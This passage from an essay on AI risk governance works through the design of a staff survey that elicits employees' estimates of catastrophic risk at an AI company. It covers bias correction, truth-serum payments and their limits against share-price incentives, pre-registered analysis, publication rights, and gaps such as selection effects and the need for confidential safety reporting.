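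It is much less clear how to apply the result to a rare disaster. Adding 15 percentage points to a 1% estimate gives 16%. If the institute instead assumes that staff misjudge the odds by a constant factor, correcting for the same bias gives 1.8%. The test questions don't show which correction is right, so the institute should publish the uncorrected estimate with the bias next to it.

#### The reward

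The institute uses the Bayesian truth serum to pay staff for saying whether their estimate is above or below 1%. The scheme suits a large staff, and using only two categories keeps their predictions of colleagues' answers simple. The institute tells staff that honest answers earn the most if most of their colleagues are honest, and it publishes the formula.

Suppose 80 people reply, and their beliefs resemble those in the accident survey. At $200 a point, with half weight on the prediction score, someone who falsely answers "below 1%" loses about $60 on average. A fixed fee of $150 ensures that honest respondents never owe money, and the total cost is about $12,600. That is cheap, and the prospect of losing $60 may be enough to make people think for a few minutes or overcome a slight reluctance to sound alarmist.

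The reward is too small to offset what an honest answer could cost an employee with $1 million in company shares. If she expects the share price to be 1% lower when 60% of staff report a risk of 1% or more than when nobody does, one such report among 80 answers costs her about $200. The institute would have to pay nearly $700 a point to outweigh that, and far more if she were worried about losing her job. The reward also gives her no reason to report her exact estimate, because 2% and 40% earn the same information score.

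#### The analysis

Before sending out the survey, the institute publishes the full questionnaire, its rules for excluding answers and the figures it will report. The main result is the median estimate of current staff, shown beside the medians of former staff and outsiders. Respondents can more easily distort pivoting and gap-based weights by lying, so the institute reports them only as secondary results. It also publishes the response rate and counts everyone's first answer, even if someone later asks to change it.

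The contract should give the institute the right to publish whatever it finds, because a company that can stop publication could do what managers did to the four prediction markets. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the redaction of sensitive information.

#### What the design would still miss

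An employer can influence the estimates long before the survey through who chooses to work there. If people who worry about the company's products tend to leave or never apply, the remaining staff can answer honestly and still give a low estimate. Inviting recent leavers helps a little, but some left over a grievance and others still own shares.

Honest error is harder to detect when everyone shares it. Staff and outsiders read the same research and use the same tests, so if those tests miss a dangerous ability, both groups will underestimate the risk and predict each other's answers well. Checking how accurately they forecast release dates won't reveal the mistake either.

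The survey could also miss a danger that only a few people know about. If three engineers among 80 respondents have discovered that a safeguard doesn't work, their answers will hardly move the median, and the outsiders can't confirm the fault. The engineers could be more effective by describing it to someone who can investigate, so the company needs a confidential way to report safety problems as well as a survey.
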